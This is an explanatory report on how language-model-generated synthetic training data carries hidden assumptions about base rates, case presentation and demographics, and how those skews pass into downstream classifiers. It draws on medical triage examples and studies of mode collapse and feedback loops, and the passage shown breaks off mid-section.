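# How assumptions built into AI-generated training data affect the models trained on it

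## What a generated dataset assumes about the world

Synthetic data is artificial data that stands in for records of real people or events. Large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text on request, have made such data easier to produce. Developers now use them to write training examples for other models, such as exam questions, patient records and messages to a doctor. This is most appealing where real examples are hard to get. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) surveys the practice in medicine, where real exchanges are private, expert labelling is slow and expensive, and dangerous cases are rare.

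In this report, the *generator* is the model that writes the artificial examples. A *downstream model* is any model trained or tested on the generator's output. It is often much smaller than the generator and limited to one job.

A generator has to fill in many details that its user never specified. Suppose a hospital wants software that picks out emergencies from the messages patients send through its website. It cannot release the real messages, so a developer asks a language model for 10,000 patient messages, some describing an emergency, each labeled "emergency" or "routine". The request doesn't specify how many messages should describe emergencies, whether the patients in those emergencies write calmly or in fragments, whether they are old, whether they make spelling mistakes, or whether they know the name of their condition. The finished file contains an answer to all of these questions,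 whether or not anyone thought about them. This report is about how wrong answers affect the model trained on the file.

### Base rate, presentation and context

Write x for a message and y for its label. Any labelled dataset then implies three things about the world it supposedly comes from.

The *base rate*, or prevalence, written P(y), is the share of cases with a given label. If 5,000 of the 10,000 messages describe emergencies, the dataset implies that half of all messages do.

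*Presentation* is what cases with a given label look like. It is written P(x|y), the probability of message x given label y. A dataset in which every emergency message opens with crushing chest pain implies that real emergencies do too.

*Context* is the setting in which the cases arise: who is writing, where, through what channel and in what manner.

The base rate, P(y), and presentation, P(x|y), determine how often each pair of message and label occurs, since P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x|y). Both depend on context. Either can be wrong on its own. For example, a dataset may have the right share of emergencies but contain none that a triage nurse would recognise.

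A similar division is well established in medical imaging. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) distinguishes changes in how common a disease is from changes in how it shows itself in the body, and both from changes in the patient population or the equipment. In the paper's example, researchers train a model for prostate cancer on high-resolution scans of mostly younger men, and a clinic then uses it on ordinary scans of older men. Because age and image quality change together, the model may wrongly learn that image quality predicts cancer. Counting the cancers in the training set would not reveal this error of context.

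The base rate of emergencies in patient messages depends heavily on context. At the medical centre in *The Rules of Engagement*, a study of experienced users of a patient website, the message screen carries a notice with instructions to write only about non-urgent matters and to call 911 in an emergency. Most emergencies presumably go elsewhere, but some still arrive as messages. *Examining the Complexity of Patient-Outpatient Care Team Secure Message Communication* reports an urgent medical matter in 3 of 70 message threads. *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* (Liu, Kaercher and colleagues, 2024) examines 4.7 million messages to doctors in northern California, of which 7.6% were labelled "emergent", meaning that staff should look at them quickly. An algorithm assigned that label, so the figure counts suspected rather than confirmed emergencies,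 but the rates in both studies are far below half.

Artificial datasets often have quite different proportions from real ones, sometimes for good reason. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) built a public test of whether models can tell which of two patients needs attention sooner. The artificial part of the test has ten messages at each of six levels of urgency, so one message in six needs emergency care. The team chose this base rate deliberately, and it is sensible for comparing pairs, but it would poorly describe an inbox. Their experts wrote the messages by hand instead of trusting a generator with the presentation, because language models had difficulty matching the tone and style of real patients.

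### Where a generator's assumptions come from

Some of the assumptions come from the prompt that the developer writes. Apartsin and Aperstein describe a system for sorting messages from women recovering from a caesarean section. The prompt for each of the roughly 3,000 generated messages specified the severity of the case and a profile of the writer. This lets the developer directly control the proportions of severity levels and writer profiles. Anything the prompt leaves out depends on what they call "the model's priors".

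A prompt can fix the label of each message in advance, as in the caesarean system, or it can state the desired percentages and leave the generator to follow them, which works badly. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to describe a person wearing a coat, with target percentages taken from the United States census. Each model produced 1,000 descriptions, each in a separate call. The target for men was 49.5%, but OpenAI's GPT-4o produced 75% men and Meta's Llama 4 produced 2.8%. The target for Hispanic people was 20%, and GPT-4o produced none. Another Llama model put 96% of its people in green coats, although the prompt asked for seven colours equally often.

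The models erred in opposite directions on sex, so developers can't correct for a single "language model bias". They all erred in the same direction on height. The instructions called for a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 cm, but every model produced one between about 1 and 6 cm, so the data included almost no very tall or very short people. A developer who checks only the average height can miss this, because the average can still look roughly right.

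Part of the explanation is that, in separate calls, the generator has no record of what it has already written, so it cannot correct for having just described forty men in a row. Zhao and colleagues asked eleven models for numbers from 15 standard probability distributions. Ten of the models failed on every distribution when they generated each number in a separate call. The models did somewhat better when they generated all 1,000 numbers in a single response, and the best passed on 40% of the distributions. The usual remedy is to have ordinary software draw the random values.

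Examples in the prompt are another source. Developers often paste in a few real cases to show what they want, and the generator picks up their proportions along with their format. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, studied this with tables of personal records and describe the output as a blend:

D_G ≈ (1 − α_k) D_0 + α_k Φ(D_P)

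D_G is the distribution of the generated data, D_0 is the distribution the model produces without examples, and D_P is the distribution of the k examples in the prompt. Φ is the slight change the model makes to D_P when reproducing it, and the weight α_k lies between 0 and 1. Recasens and colleagues offer the formula as a way of thinking and do not estimate α_k, but their measurements fit it. As they raised the share of one racial group among the examples, its share in the output rose roughly in a straight line, and the influence of the examples grew with their number in all four models they tried. If the hospital's developer pasted in eighty messages from a file of past emergencies, then according to the formula the generated inbox would probably lean heavily towards emergencies.

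The remaining term, D_0, is the generator's own tendency to favour certain outputs, which shows up even in trivial tasks. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models that had to pick a value at random with equal probability chose numbers such as 7 and 42 too often, and chose "up" too often from a list of five game commands. This matters little for game commands, but a request for "a patient message" also requires a choice among a huge number of possibilities, and the favourites there are much harder to spot.

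### What the base rate does to an alarm

Explaining why proportions matter requires four measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of actual positives that a test catches, which here means the share of real emergencies that the software flags. *Specificity* is the share of actual negatives that it clears, which here means the share of routine messages that it leaves unflagged. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that really are positive, so it determines how often staff who open a flagged message find a real emergency. The fourth measure, calibration, is covered later.

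Suppose the hospital's classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and that 1% of real messages are emergencies. Among 10,000 messages, 100 are emergencies, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 routine messages, or 495. Of the 585 flagged messages, 90 are emergencies, or about 15%. Staff would open six or seven flagged messages for every emergency they found.

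When the same classifier runs on a generated set in which half the messages are emergencies, it flags 4,500 of the 5,000 emergencies and 250 of the 5,000 routine messages, so about 95% of its alarms are right. The table's middle column uses the 7.6% from Liu and colleagues as if it were a true emergency rate.

| Per 10,000 messages | 1% emergencies | 7.6% emergencies | 50% emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
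| Emergencies flagged | 90 | 684 | 4,500 |
| Emergencies missed | 10 | 76 | 500 |
| False alarms | 495 | 462 | 250 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 15% | 60% | 95% |
| Share of all messages sorted correctly | 95% | 95% | 93% |

In general, with base rate π,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

Overall accuracy, shown in the last row of the table, is only slightly higher in the column where most alarms are false, so a developer who reports only accuracy will miss the problem. The effect is familiar to developers of medical tests. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide to gathering evidence for such tests, describes a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity whose positive predictive value falls from 82% to 19% as prevalence falls from 50% to 5%.

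The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are constant. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating them as stable for practical purposes, but acknowledges that features of the study or population can change them. This caveat is important for generated data because the generator determines the mix of mild and obvious cases, and both figures depend on that mix (this is known in medicine as the spectrum effect).

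Many classifiers give a probability as well as a yes or no, so their *calibration* also matters, meaning the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that if a well-calibrated model gives patients a 10% risk, 10 in 100 of them have the condition. A model from a setting where a condition is common may overstate the risk where it is rarer. The paper also gives an example of the harm poor calibration can do. Of two British models for heart disease, one was marginally better at ranking patients by risk but overestimated the risk itself. At the usual threshold, it would have selected 206 men in every 1,000 for treatment, compared with 110 for the better-calibrated model.

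Base rates do not explain every such failure. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease built on data from patients, 31% of whom had the disease. When researchers tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% of patients had the disease, its risk estimates were too high. The difference in base rates alone should have made them too low, so something else about the patients or the model must have differed as well.

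### Training a model wrongly and measuring it wrongly

In the worked case, the classifier stayed the same and only the test set changed. The only harm was a misleading measurement. A hospital that believed the 95% figure would buy a system whose alarms are mostly false.

Generated data can also harm the classifier itself. A classifier trained on a dataset that is half emergencies may treat emergencies as common and flag doubtful messages too readily, which lowers its specificity in real use. If the generated patients all report "palpitations", the classifier may also miss a real patient who writes "my heart skips", and adjusting the threshold later would not teach it that phrase.

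Generated data can make a model worse when used for training and hide the model's faults when used for testing, and these two harms have different remedies. Testing on real data exposes a model that was badly trained on generated examples, but does not improve it. A team that both trains and tests on generated messages lacks this check. Apartsin and Aperstein warn that generated text may differ from genuine messages in its vocabulary, errors or class balance, and that a model can then do worse on real text in ways that a test on more generated text cannot detect. They report a score on real patients' writing for only one of the thirteen medical applications they present.

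That application also suggests that an unrealistic proportion is not always a mistake. Its developers wanted to find the few questions about medication that signal real danger. They started from 5,000 real forum questions and had a generator write extra dangerous ones for training, deliberately making danger more common than it is in reality. At a base rate of 1%, a realistic set of 10,000 messages would contain only 100 emergencies to learn from. On real questions, the language model they used as a classifier improved from 0.78 to 0.85 on a score that gives both classes equal weight.

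### Four views and three questions

One view is that models trained on generated data inherit the generator's skews and may enlarge them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this "bias inheritance" in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. A second view is that developers can set the proportions in a dataset or correct wrong ones, since, according to *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, differences in prevalence are easy to accommodate, at least in simple linear models. A third view is that unrepresentative cases are the main problem. Castro and colleagues argue that reweighting can correct for a known change in prevalence, but that a change in how a disease manifests itself can't be corrected without strong assumptions. A fourth view is that enough real data keeps the distortion small. Its supporters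 can point to a 2024 result by Gerstgrasser and others, cited by Li and colleagues, that mixing in real data eases model collapse. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) describes model collapse as a process in which models progressively lose the ability to represent improbable events.

These views differ on three questions of fact. The first is whether trained models keep the proportions of their training data. If they mostly do not, the case for inheritance is much weaker, and there is less to correct. The second is whether generated examples cover the cases that come up in use. Reweighting can make a rare kind of message count for more, but it cannot supply a kind that the generator never wrote. The third is whether tests on generated cases predict results with real people. If they do not, a developer without real data cannot answer the first two questions.

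## How generated cases differ from real populations

The four views differ on what happens once a dataset exists, but they share the premise that a language model left to choose its own cases produces a population unlike the real one, often by a wide margin. The best measurements come from medicine, because researchers can compare generated patients with health agencies' published figures on who has which disease.

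### Patients with a named disease

Researchers usually compare generated cases with real populations by using clinical vignettes, the short fictional case descriptions that medical schools use in teaching and exams. They ask a model many times for a patient with a particular disease and full demographic details, then compare the resulting patients with published statistics. Zack, Lehman and colleagues did this in 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4 and 18 conditions. The share of at least one racial group was wrong by more than 20 percentage points in 12 of the conditions, and the share of women was wrong by as much in 12, according to *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026).

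Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, applied the method to 15 cardiovascular diseases, with 1,000 generated patients per disease from each of two models. Of GPT-4's 1,000 heart failure patients, 901 were men, although men make up about half of real cases. Of its 1,000 patients with high blood pressure, 878 were men, compared with about 49% of real patients. GPT-4 produced too many men for 14 of the 15 diseases, by 30 percentage points on average. The team chose some of the diseases because they differ between the sexes or are thought to, so this average probably doesn't hold for medicine as a whole.

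GPT-4o, the later model, did better, but it still produced too many men for 11 diseases, by an average of 19 points, and too many women for the other four, by an average of 17. Because these errors partly cancel, a developer who pooled all 15,000 patients would find a surplus of men of only about 9 points, even though the average error for a single disease is more than 18 points.

Docking and colleagues tested whether reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, would do even better. They generated 36,000 vignettes with OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, using Zack's 18 conditions and prompts that specified a United States population. The table gives each group's share among the generated patients minus its published share, in percentage points. Each entry is the median over the 18 conditions, with the range in brackets.

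| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

By the 20-point standard, o3-mini misrepresented at least one racial group in 14 conditions and DeepSeek-R1 in 16, compared with 12 for GPT-4. For sex, the counts were 10 for o3-mini and 12 for DeepSeek-R1. Docking and colleagues took the GPT-4 figures from the earlier publication rather than rerunning the model, so the comparison is better evidence that the other two models did not improve on GPT-4 than that they did worse.

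Whichever sex was the majority of patients in the published figures was a larger majority in the generated cases. A generator that wrote the most likely patient every time would make this error, turning a 60% majority into 100%.

Race needs a different explanation, since Black patients are a minority of real cases for many of the conditions where the models overproduced them. Docking and colleagues read the written reasoning behind 20 of DeepSeek-R1's vignettes. It contained phrases such as "more prevalent in" a certain group, and no actual figures. That is a fact about risk within a group, and it does not settle what share of patients the group makes up. Suppose a disease is three times as common among Black Americans as among everyone else, and that Black Americans are 13% of the population. Their share of patients is

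(0.13 × 3) / (0.13 × 3 + 0.87 × 1) ≈ 31%.

If a model always picks a Black patient because a condition is "more prevalent in Black people," 100% of the patients it generates with that condition will be Black. Docking and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may increase this error because the model states the association before picking a patient. They examined twenty traces, which are too few to establish this, and they describe this part of their work as exploratory.

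Neither mechanism explains why GPT-4 overrepresents men among heart failure patients, because there is no male majority among real patients to exaggerate. Krieger and colleagues point instead to the models' training text, in which women with heart disease have long been underrepresented.

The same team also tested GPT-4o's diagnoses, which is relevant because developers often use the generator to label cases too. They took 50 real hospital notes, changed only the patient's sex, and asked the model for the ten most likely diagnoses 100 times per version. In eight notes the correct diagnosis ranked lower when the patient was a woman, and in three it ranked lower when the patient was a man. The largest gap was just under three places, and all the notes came from one hospital's database, so the clinical importance is unclear. Still, a generated dataset could have one skew in who the patients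 are and another in how the generator labels them.

### Patients with no disease named

A prompt that names no disease leaves even more of the patient's details up to the model. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O’Malley (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and a small version of GPT-4 to play a patient in the United Kingdom, 250 times each. They deliberately gave no instructions about age, sex or ethnicity, and compared the results with the 2021 census of England and Wales.

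Neither GPT-3.5 nor the small GPT-4 model produced a patient under 25 or over 56, though 29% of the census population is under 25 and about 24% is 60 or over. The small GPT-4 model put 177 of its 250 patients between 45 and 49. Men made up 92.8% of its patients, against 64.7% for GPT-3.5. It also used only nine full names, with 186 patients named John and 211 with the surname Smith. Real patients tend to be older than the general population, so the generated ages would probably match hospital records even less well than they match the census.

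Software that estimates ethnicity from names classed 74.4% of the patients generated by GPT-3.5 as White British, exactly the census share. It placed none in any of the Asian or Black categories, which together make up more than a tenth of the population. A developer who checked only the largest group would have missed this.

Veenhuizen and O'Malley also had an image generator draw portraits for the 18 most common names. None of the people in the portraits was obese or had tattoos, piercings or an unusual haircut. Counting the men and women would not reveal this error, because it is in how people are presented rather than in their proportions.

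All the models in these patient studies date from early 2025 or before. Evidence on newer models comes from simpler experiments that test whether a model can follow a stated probability. These experiments also help explain the results of the patient studies.

### Describing a population and sampling from it

To produce a realistic population one case at a time, a generator must represent the proportions roughly correctly and pick each case at random according to them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested these two abilities separately. They told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and in 200 calls it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B, so the instruction did have an effect. But when they asked for the whole distribution in one call,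 GPT-4o correctly gave 70% and 30%.

Jang and colleagues scored the results by *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it equals the share of cases that would have to change for the two to match. For the 70/30 task, answering A every time scores 0.30. They tried eight ways of asking for one answer per call, including warning the model about its bias, showing it examples and telling it to reason step by step. Each method's average distance over five tasks was between 0.43 and 0.52. Asking for a list of answers, or for the probabilities, reduced the distance to 0.03.

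Developers often try to increase variety by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each next word more random. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and at temperature T the odds of the top word over the second are e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the gap between their scores. On some tasks Jang and colleagues measured gaps above 14, which at the normal temperature of 1 means odds of more than a million to one. Getting 70/30 odds from a gap of 14 would take a temperature of 14 / ln(7/3), or about 16.5, but the service they used allows at most 2.

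The lists work because GPT-4o composes each one with the right counts in it, rather than drawing 20 answers at random. The order of the answers was almost the same every time, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96 between lists, whereas random draws would have come in a different order each time. With lists of five, every task was within 0.20 of its target, but with lists of one item the failure came back in full. A developer who keeps whole lists therefore gets about the right mix, while one who keeps only the first item of each list is likely to get the same case over and over.

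A model that has just read "70% A" only has to repeat it, so Jang and colleagues also used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, without giving the answer in the prompt. The common way to simulate a survey is to describe imaginary respondents, ask the model to answer as each one, and pool the answers. This gave a distance of 0.46 from the real results, while asking GPT-4o directly how the public had answered gave 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where its direct descriptions were worst, they were closer than the simulated respondents, at 0.34 against 0.49. But 0.22 is still a large error, since more than a fifth of the answers would have to change to match the real results. When the team put the same question to the same imaginary respondent 50 times, 57% of the combinations of question and respondent produced the same answer every time.

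Newer models still fail in this way, but to different degrees. Jang and colleagues repeated the tasks with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3. The models missed the target by more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task when they gave one answer at a time, but were within 0.05 in all 25 when they gave lists. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 returned its most common answer in only 11% of calls.

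*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports two more cases, from Google's newer Gemini models. In one, the model guards four servers and must choose one to inspect each time, with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one particular server in only about one call in a thousand, so an attacker who noticed and targeted that server would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a random guard. In the other, the models wrote multiple-choice questions with four options and put the correct answer at C far too often. A set of exam questions produced this way would have a lopsided answer key even if every question were sound.

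### A pull towards the ideal

If a generator tends to settle on one answer, that answer isn't always the average or the most common one. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring Value Biases* that GPT-4's choices lean towards what the model treats as good.

One experiment used an invented hobby, "glubbing", so the model can't have learned anything about it beforehand. The prompt listed the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 hours. One version described glubbing as healthy and gave better grades to people who did more of it. Another gave better grades to people who did less. GPT-4 then had to give either the average or the first number of hours that came to mind. Its averages were accurate in both versions, but the first numbers averaged 46.7 hours when more glubbing earned better grades and 36.5 when less did. The first numbers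 did not shift significantly when the prompt had no grades or random ones.

The companion test on real habits is weaker than it looks. GPT-4 gave an average, an ideal and a spontaneous number for 36 quantities, such as hours of television a day or parking tickets a year, and for 24 of them the spontaneous number was on the ideal side of the average. But most of the spontaneous numbers were close to 3 whatever the question, including 3.7 for the calories a person eats in a day. The ideal was usually lower than the average, and often zero, so an answer near 3 would fall on the ideal side whenever the average was higher than that. Some of the result may only reflect GPT-4's tendency to answer with numbers near 3.

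In a third test, GPT-4 rated short descriptions of, for example, high-school teachers and hospitals on how average, ideal and prototypical each one was. For 39 of the 46 descriptions, the "prototypical" rating was on the ideal side of the "average" rating. A developer who asks for a "typical" patient may therefore get one who is closer to ideal than the average patient is.

*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), a summary of the team's later study, extends the finding to 500 concepts and 15 models. It reports that the effect grows with model size and with the training that turns a model into an assistant. In its medical example, GPT-4 acted as a doctor and estimated how long patients would take to recover. Its estimates were shorter than its own stated averages more often than chance would explain. Patient records generated with this tendency would make recovery look too quick.

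### Why training favours typical answers

A language model begins as a *base model*, trained only to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. In the final stages, people compare or rate answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the raters are part of the problem because people tend to prefer familiar text, a tendency they call *typicality bias*.

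They write the reward that an answer y to a prompt x receives as

reward(x, y) = quality(x, y) + λ log p_base(y | x) + noise,

where p_base(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives to the answer, a stand-in for how typical it is. If λ is above zero, raters give extra credit for typicality. To estimate λ, the team took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same score for correctness, so a difference in their helpfulness ratings had to come from something else. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model as the yardstick and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. This shows that raters favoured predictable text among equally correct answers. It does not quite show that they favoured it for being predictable, since clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful.

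The next step is algebra. Preference training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trained model satisfies

p_trained(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x)^γ × exp(quality(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + λ/β.

Whenever λ is positive, γ is greater than 1, and the trained model exaggerates the base model's differences in probability between equally good answers. If the base model gives 60% to a description of a male patient and 40% to an equally good description of a female patient, the man's share rises to 69% with γ = 2, 88% with γ = 5, and 98% with γ = 10. This can happen without anyone having preferred male patients. Because a request for "a patient" has a vast number of equally acceptable answers, a small preference for the typical can determine which one the model gives.

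Researchers call the resulting loss of variety *mode collapse*, after the mode, the most common value in a distribution. (Model collapse, which comes from repeated training on model output, is a separate problem.) Typicality bias explains only part of mode collapse. Jang and colleagues measured OLMo 2, a model whose developers released every training stage. Its average distance from the target distributions rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a last stage of reinforcement learning. About two fifths of the increase came before any preference training. Mistral 7B, which according to its public description had no training on human preferences, also had a larger distance in its assistant version (0.45) than in its base version (0.20). Every base model they tested also failed on some tasks. Further training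 on ordinary text and code did no harm in the one family where they could check, which suggests that the problem comes from training a model to be an assistant.

Generated cases can vary too much or too little compared with real populations. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models produce too much variety on some datasets, and that further training can correct both errors.

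### Asking for several cases with their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training, which they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. Even the model's most typical response to this request is a range of jokes rather than one particular joke. The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below, say, 1%, which pushes the model towards the rare cases in the tail of the distribution.

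*Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as with ordinary prompts, and larger gains for more capable models. But a dataset can be diverse and still have the wrong proportions, so the paper's comparison with real people is more informative. The team simulated conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity, and compared the donations with those in real conversations. Verbalized sampling brought the simulated donations closer to the human ones, and with GPT-4.1 it did about as well as a smaller model trained specifically on the real conversations.

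Verbalized sampling also improved training data for mathematics. The team had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition problems by each of several methods, had another model solve them, and trained small models on the results. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 27.2% on three sets of test problems before training. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered its average to 26.1%. Training on problems requested in plain lists raised it to 30.5%, and training on problems from verbalized sampling raised it to 32.7%, or 34.8% when the sampling was spread over several turns of conversation.

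Asking for a list therefore gave about two thirds of the gain over single requests. Other evidence also suggests that stating probabilities adds little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a request for all possible answers at once, on simple questions with many valid answers. When the models could give up to 1,000 answers, Llama 8B covered 97.8% of the valid ones with stated probabilities and 96.5% without. For GPT-4o, the figures were 92.2% and 94.1%. Jang and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between verbalized sampling and their request for a distribution. The benefit seems to come mainly from having the generator produce many cases together, so that each can depend on the others.

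### How examples in the prompt shift the mix

Developers can also steer a generator by showing it examples. In the formula of Recasens and colleagues, the weight α_k determines how strongly k examples influence the output relative to the model's own tendencies. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the people a model generates without examples are Black, and that 60% of the people in the prompt's examples are Black. If α_k is 0.3, 25% of the people in the output will be Black. If α_k is 0.9, 55% will be. Instead of α_k, Recasens and colleagues measured how much the whole output shifted for a given shift in the examples, and used that slope as a guide.

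For each setting, a model wrote 5,000 census-style records, two per call, and the team replaced the examples in the prompt every ten calls so that no single set would dominate. As a baseline, the team used the output a model produced after seeing examples typical of its own unprompted records, because a prompt without examples would have differed in format and length. They then changed the race or sex in a chosen fraction of those examples and kept everything else the same.

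With 20 examples, the target group's share of the output moved only part of the way from the baseline towards its share in the prompt. With 40 and 60 it moved further, and with 80 the two shares were close. Some models followed their examples much more closely than others. Changing the sex of the people in the examples moved the overall output less than changing their race did, so examples do not override the model's own tendencies equally for every attribute.

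The generators also copied relationships between attributes. In one experiment, the prompt asked for equal numbers of men and women, but the examples gave women a rising share of high incomes. As that share rose, so did the generated women's incomes, more steeply with 80 examples than with 20, while the share of high earners among generated men stayed near one half. Another experiment raised the share of high incomes among Black women and white men and lowered it among white women and Black men, and the generator reproduced this pattern too. Checking income by sex and by race separately could miss the pattern, because the changes largely offset each other in each check. Recasens and colleagues found that skews planted in this way can affect classifiers trained on the generated records.

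More examples help only to the extent that they represent the real population, and even a random sample often misses rare cases. Suppose 1% of a hospital's messages describe emergencies and a developer pastes 20 randomly chosen messages into the prompt. The chance that none of them describes an emergency is 0.99^20, or about 82%. With 80 messages, the chance is still about 45%, and with that many examples the generator follows them closely.

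## The view that trained models inherit a generator's assumptions

On this view, a trained model inherits its generator's errors by default. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the frequencies in the data, without distinguishing frequencies that describe the world from those that come from the generator's assumptions. For example, nine in ten of the heart failure patients GPT-4 generated were men. For a classifier trained on those patients, being male is as good a clue to heart failure as any real symptom that is equally common among them. Proponents also argue that common ways of using the model enlarge these errors and that the usual accuracy scores don't reveal them.

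### How a frequency becomes a decision

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Suppose some training messages look the same to the model, and a share p of them have the label "emergency". If the model gives each one a probability q of being an emergency, its average penalty is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

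which is smallest when q = p. The best the model can do is repeat the share in its training data.

A wrong base rate enters a classifier in this way. Suppose the phrase "tight chest" is three times as common in emergency messages as in routine ones. In a generated inbox where half the messages are emergencies, 75% of the messages with that phrase are emergencies, and a well-trained classifier learns that figure. In a real inbox where 1% of messages are emergencies, the correct figure is

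(0.01 × 3) / (0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 3%.

The classifier would overstate the risk about 25 times, even if the generator had described both kinds of message perfectly.

Many systems then turn probabilities into decisions by choosing the most likely answer. If 60% of a set of indistinguishable messages in the data are emergencies, this rule labels all of them emergencies. Developers still have a good reason to use it, because it is right 60% of the time, while choosing labels at random in the learned proportions is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52).

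*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photographs of women in health care who could be either nurses or doctors. If the training data contains twice as many nurses as doctors, the most accurate classifier tags every new photograph "nurse". A model that sampled its answers would tag about two thirds of them "nurse", preserving the original proportion. The classifier exaggerates the share of nurses because the photographs are ambiguous. If every doctor wore a legible badge, the most likely answer would be correct, and the number of nurses in the training data would hardly matter.

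### When a skew grows from one model to the next

Taori and Hashimoto wanted to know what happens when a model's answers become training data for its successor. In each round of their procedure, people label m new examples, the current model labels k more, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. Write δ for the gap between the skew in a model's answers and the skew in its training data. They prove that, if δ does not grow as the dataset grows, the total distortion never exceeds

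((m + k) / m) × δ,

however many rounds there are. The limit is 5δ if models supply four fifths of the new labels, and 2δ if they supply half. So a feedback loop can be stable even when models do most of the labelling, provided that each model copies its data closely and some human labels keep arriving.

The results of one of their experiments were stable. They trained image classifiers on a dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs, and tracked the share of pictures the classifiers called dogs. Over about 90 rounds, that share rose by 0.8 percentage points when models supplied four fifths of the new labels and by 0.3 points when models supplied half.

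Predictions were not stable in another experiment, which used photographs of activities, such as cooking, for which about 70% of the labels were female. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when models supplied four fifths of the new labels and to 95% when they supplied half. Here δ was about 20 points, so the formula's upper limit on the distortion was at least 40 points, although the distortion could not exceed 30 points even if every prediction was female. For activities with mostly male labels, the share of "male" predictions rose instead.

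Both systems chose the most likely label, so doing that doesn't always amplify a skew. The dog classifier was usually confident in its answer, so the skew could change fewer of its predictions. Taori and Hashimoto also cite earlier evidence about networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. When uncertain, these networks tend to give each label about as often as it appears in the training data, as if they were sampling.

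They found the same contrast in text. A small language model, GPT-2, completed sentences and then trained partly on its own completions. When it sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it used beam search, which looks for the most probable completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Toxic language instead fell from 23% of the original data to 14.5% of the first model's output, and then to 11.5% with beam search. Amplification can therefore reduce something undesirable, although it still moves the output further from the data.

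Ordinary measures of quality can improve while a skew grows. The dog classifiers became more accurate over the rounds because their training set grew tenfold. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports something similar in language models trained repeatedly on generated text. In its experiments with a dataset of professional biographies, disparities between demographic groups grew well before the usual signs of model collapse, while perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was improving. The effect was strongest when models trained repeatedly on their own output.

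### Gains for men and losses for women

Li and colleagues, who named bias inheritance, tested it by mixing real and generated data, with generated text making up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the training set. The same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, generated the text and was then trained on the mixture. For the experiments on gender, the real data consisted of biographies of people in six professions. The researchers used six kinds of prompt to introduce bias deliberately, for example through explicit comparisons between groups or through names. A seventh, "neutral" kind contained no cues about gender and no instruction to balance men and women.

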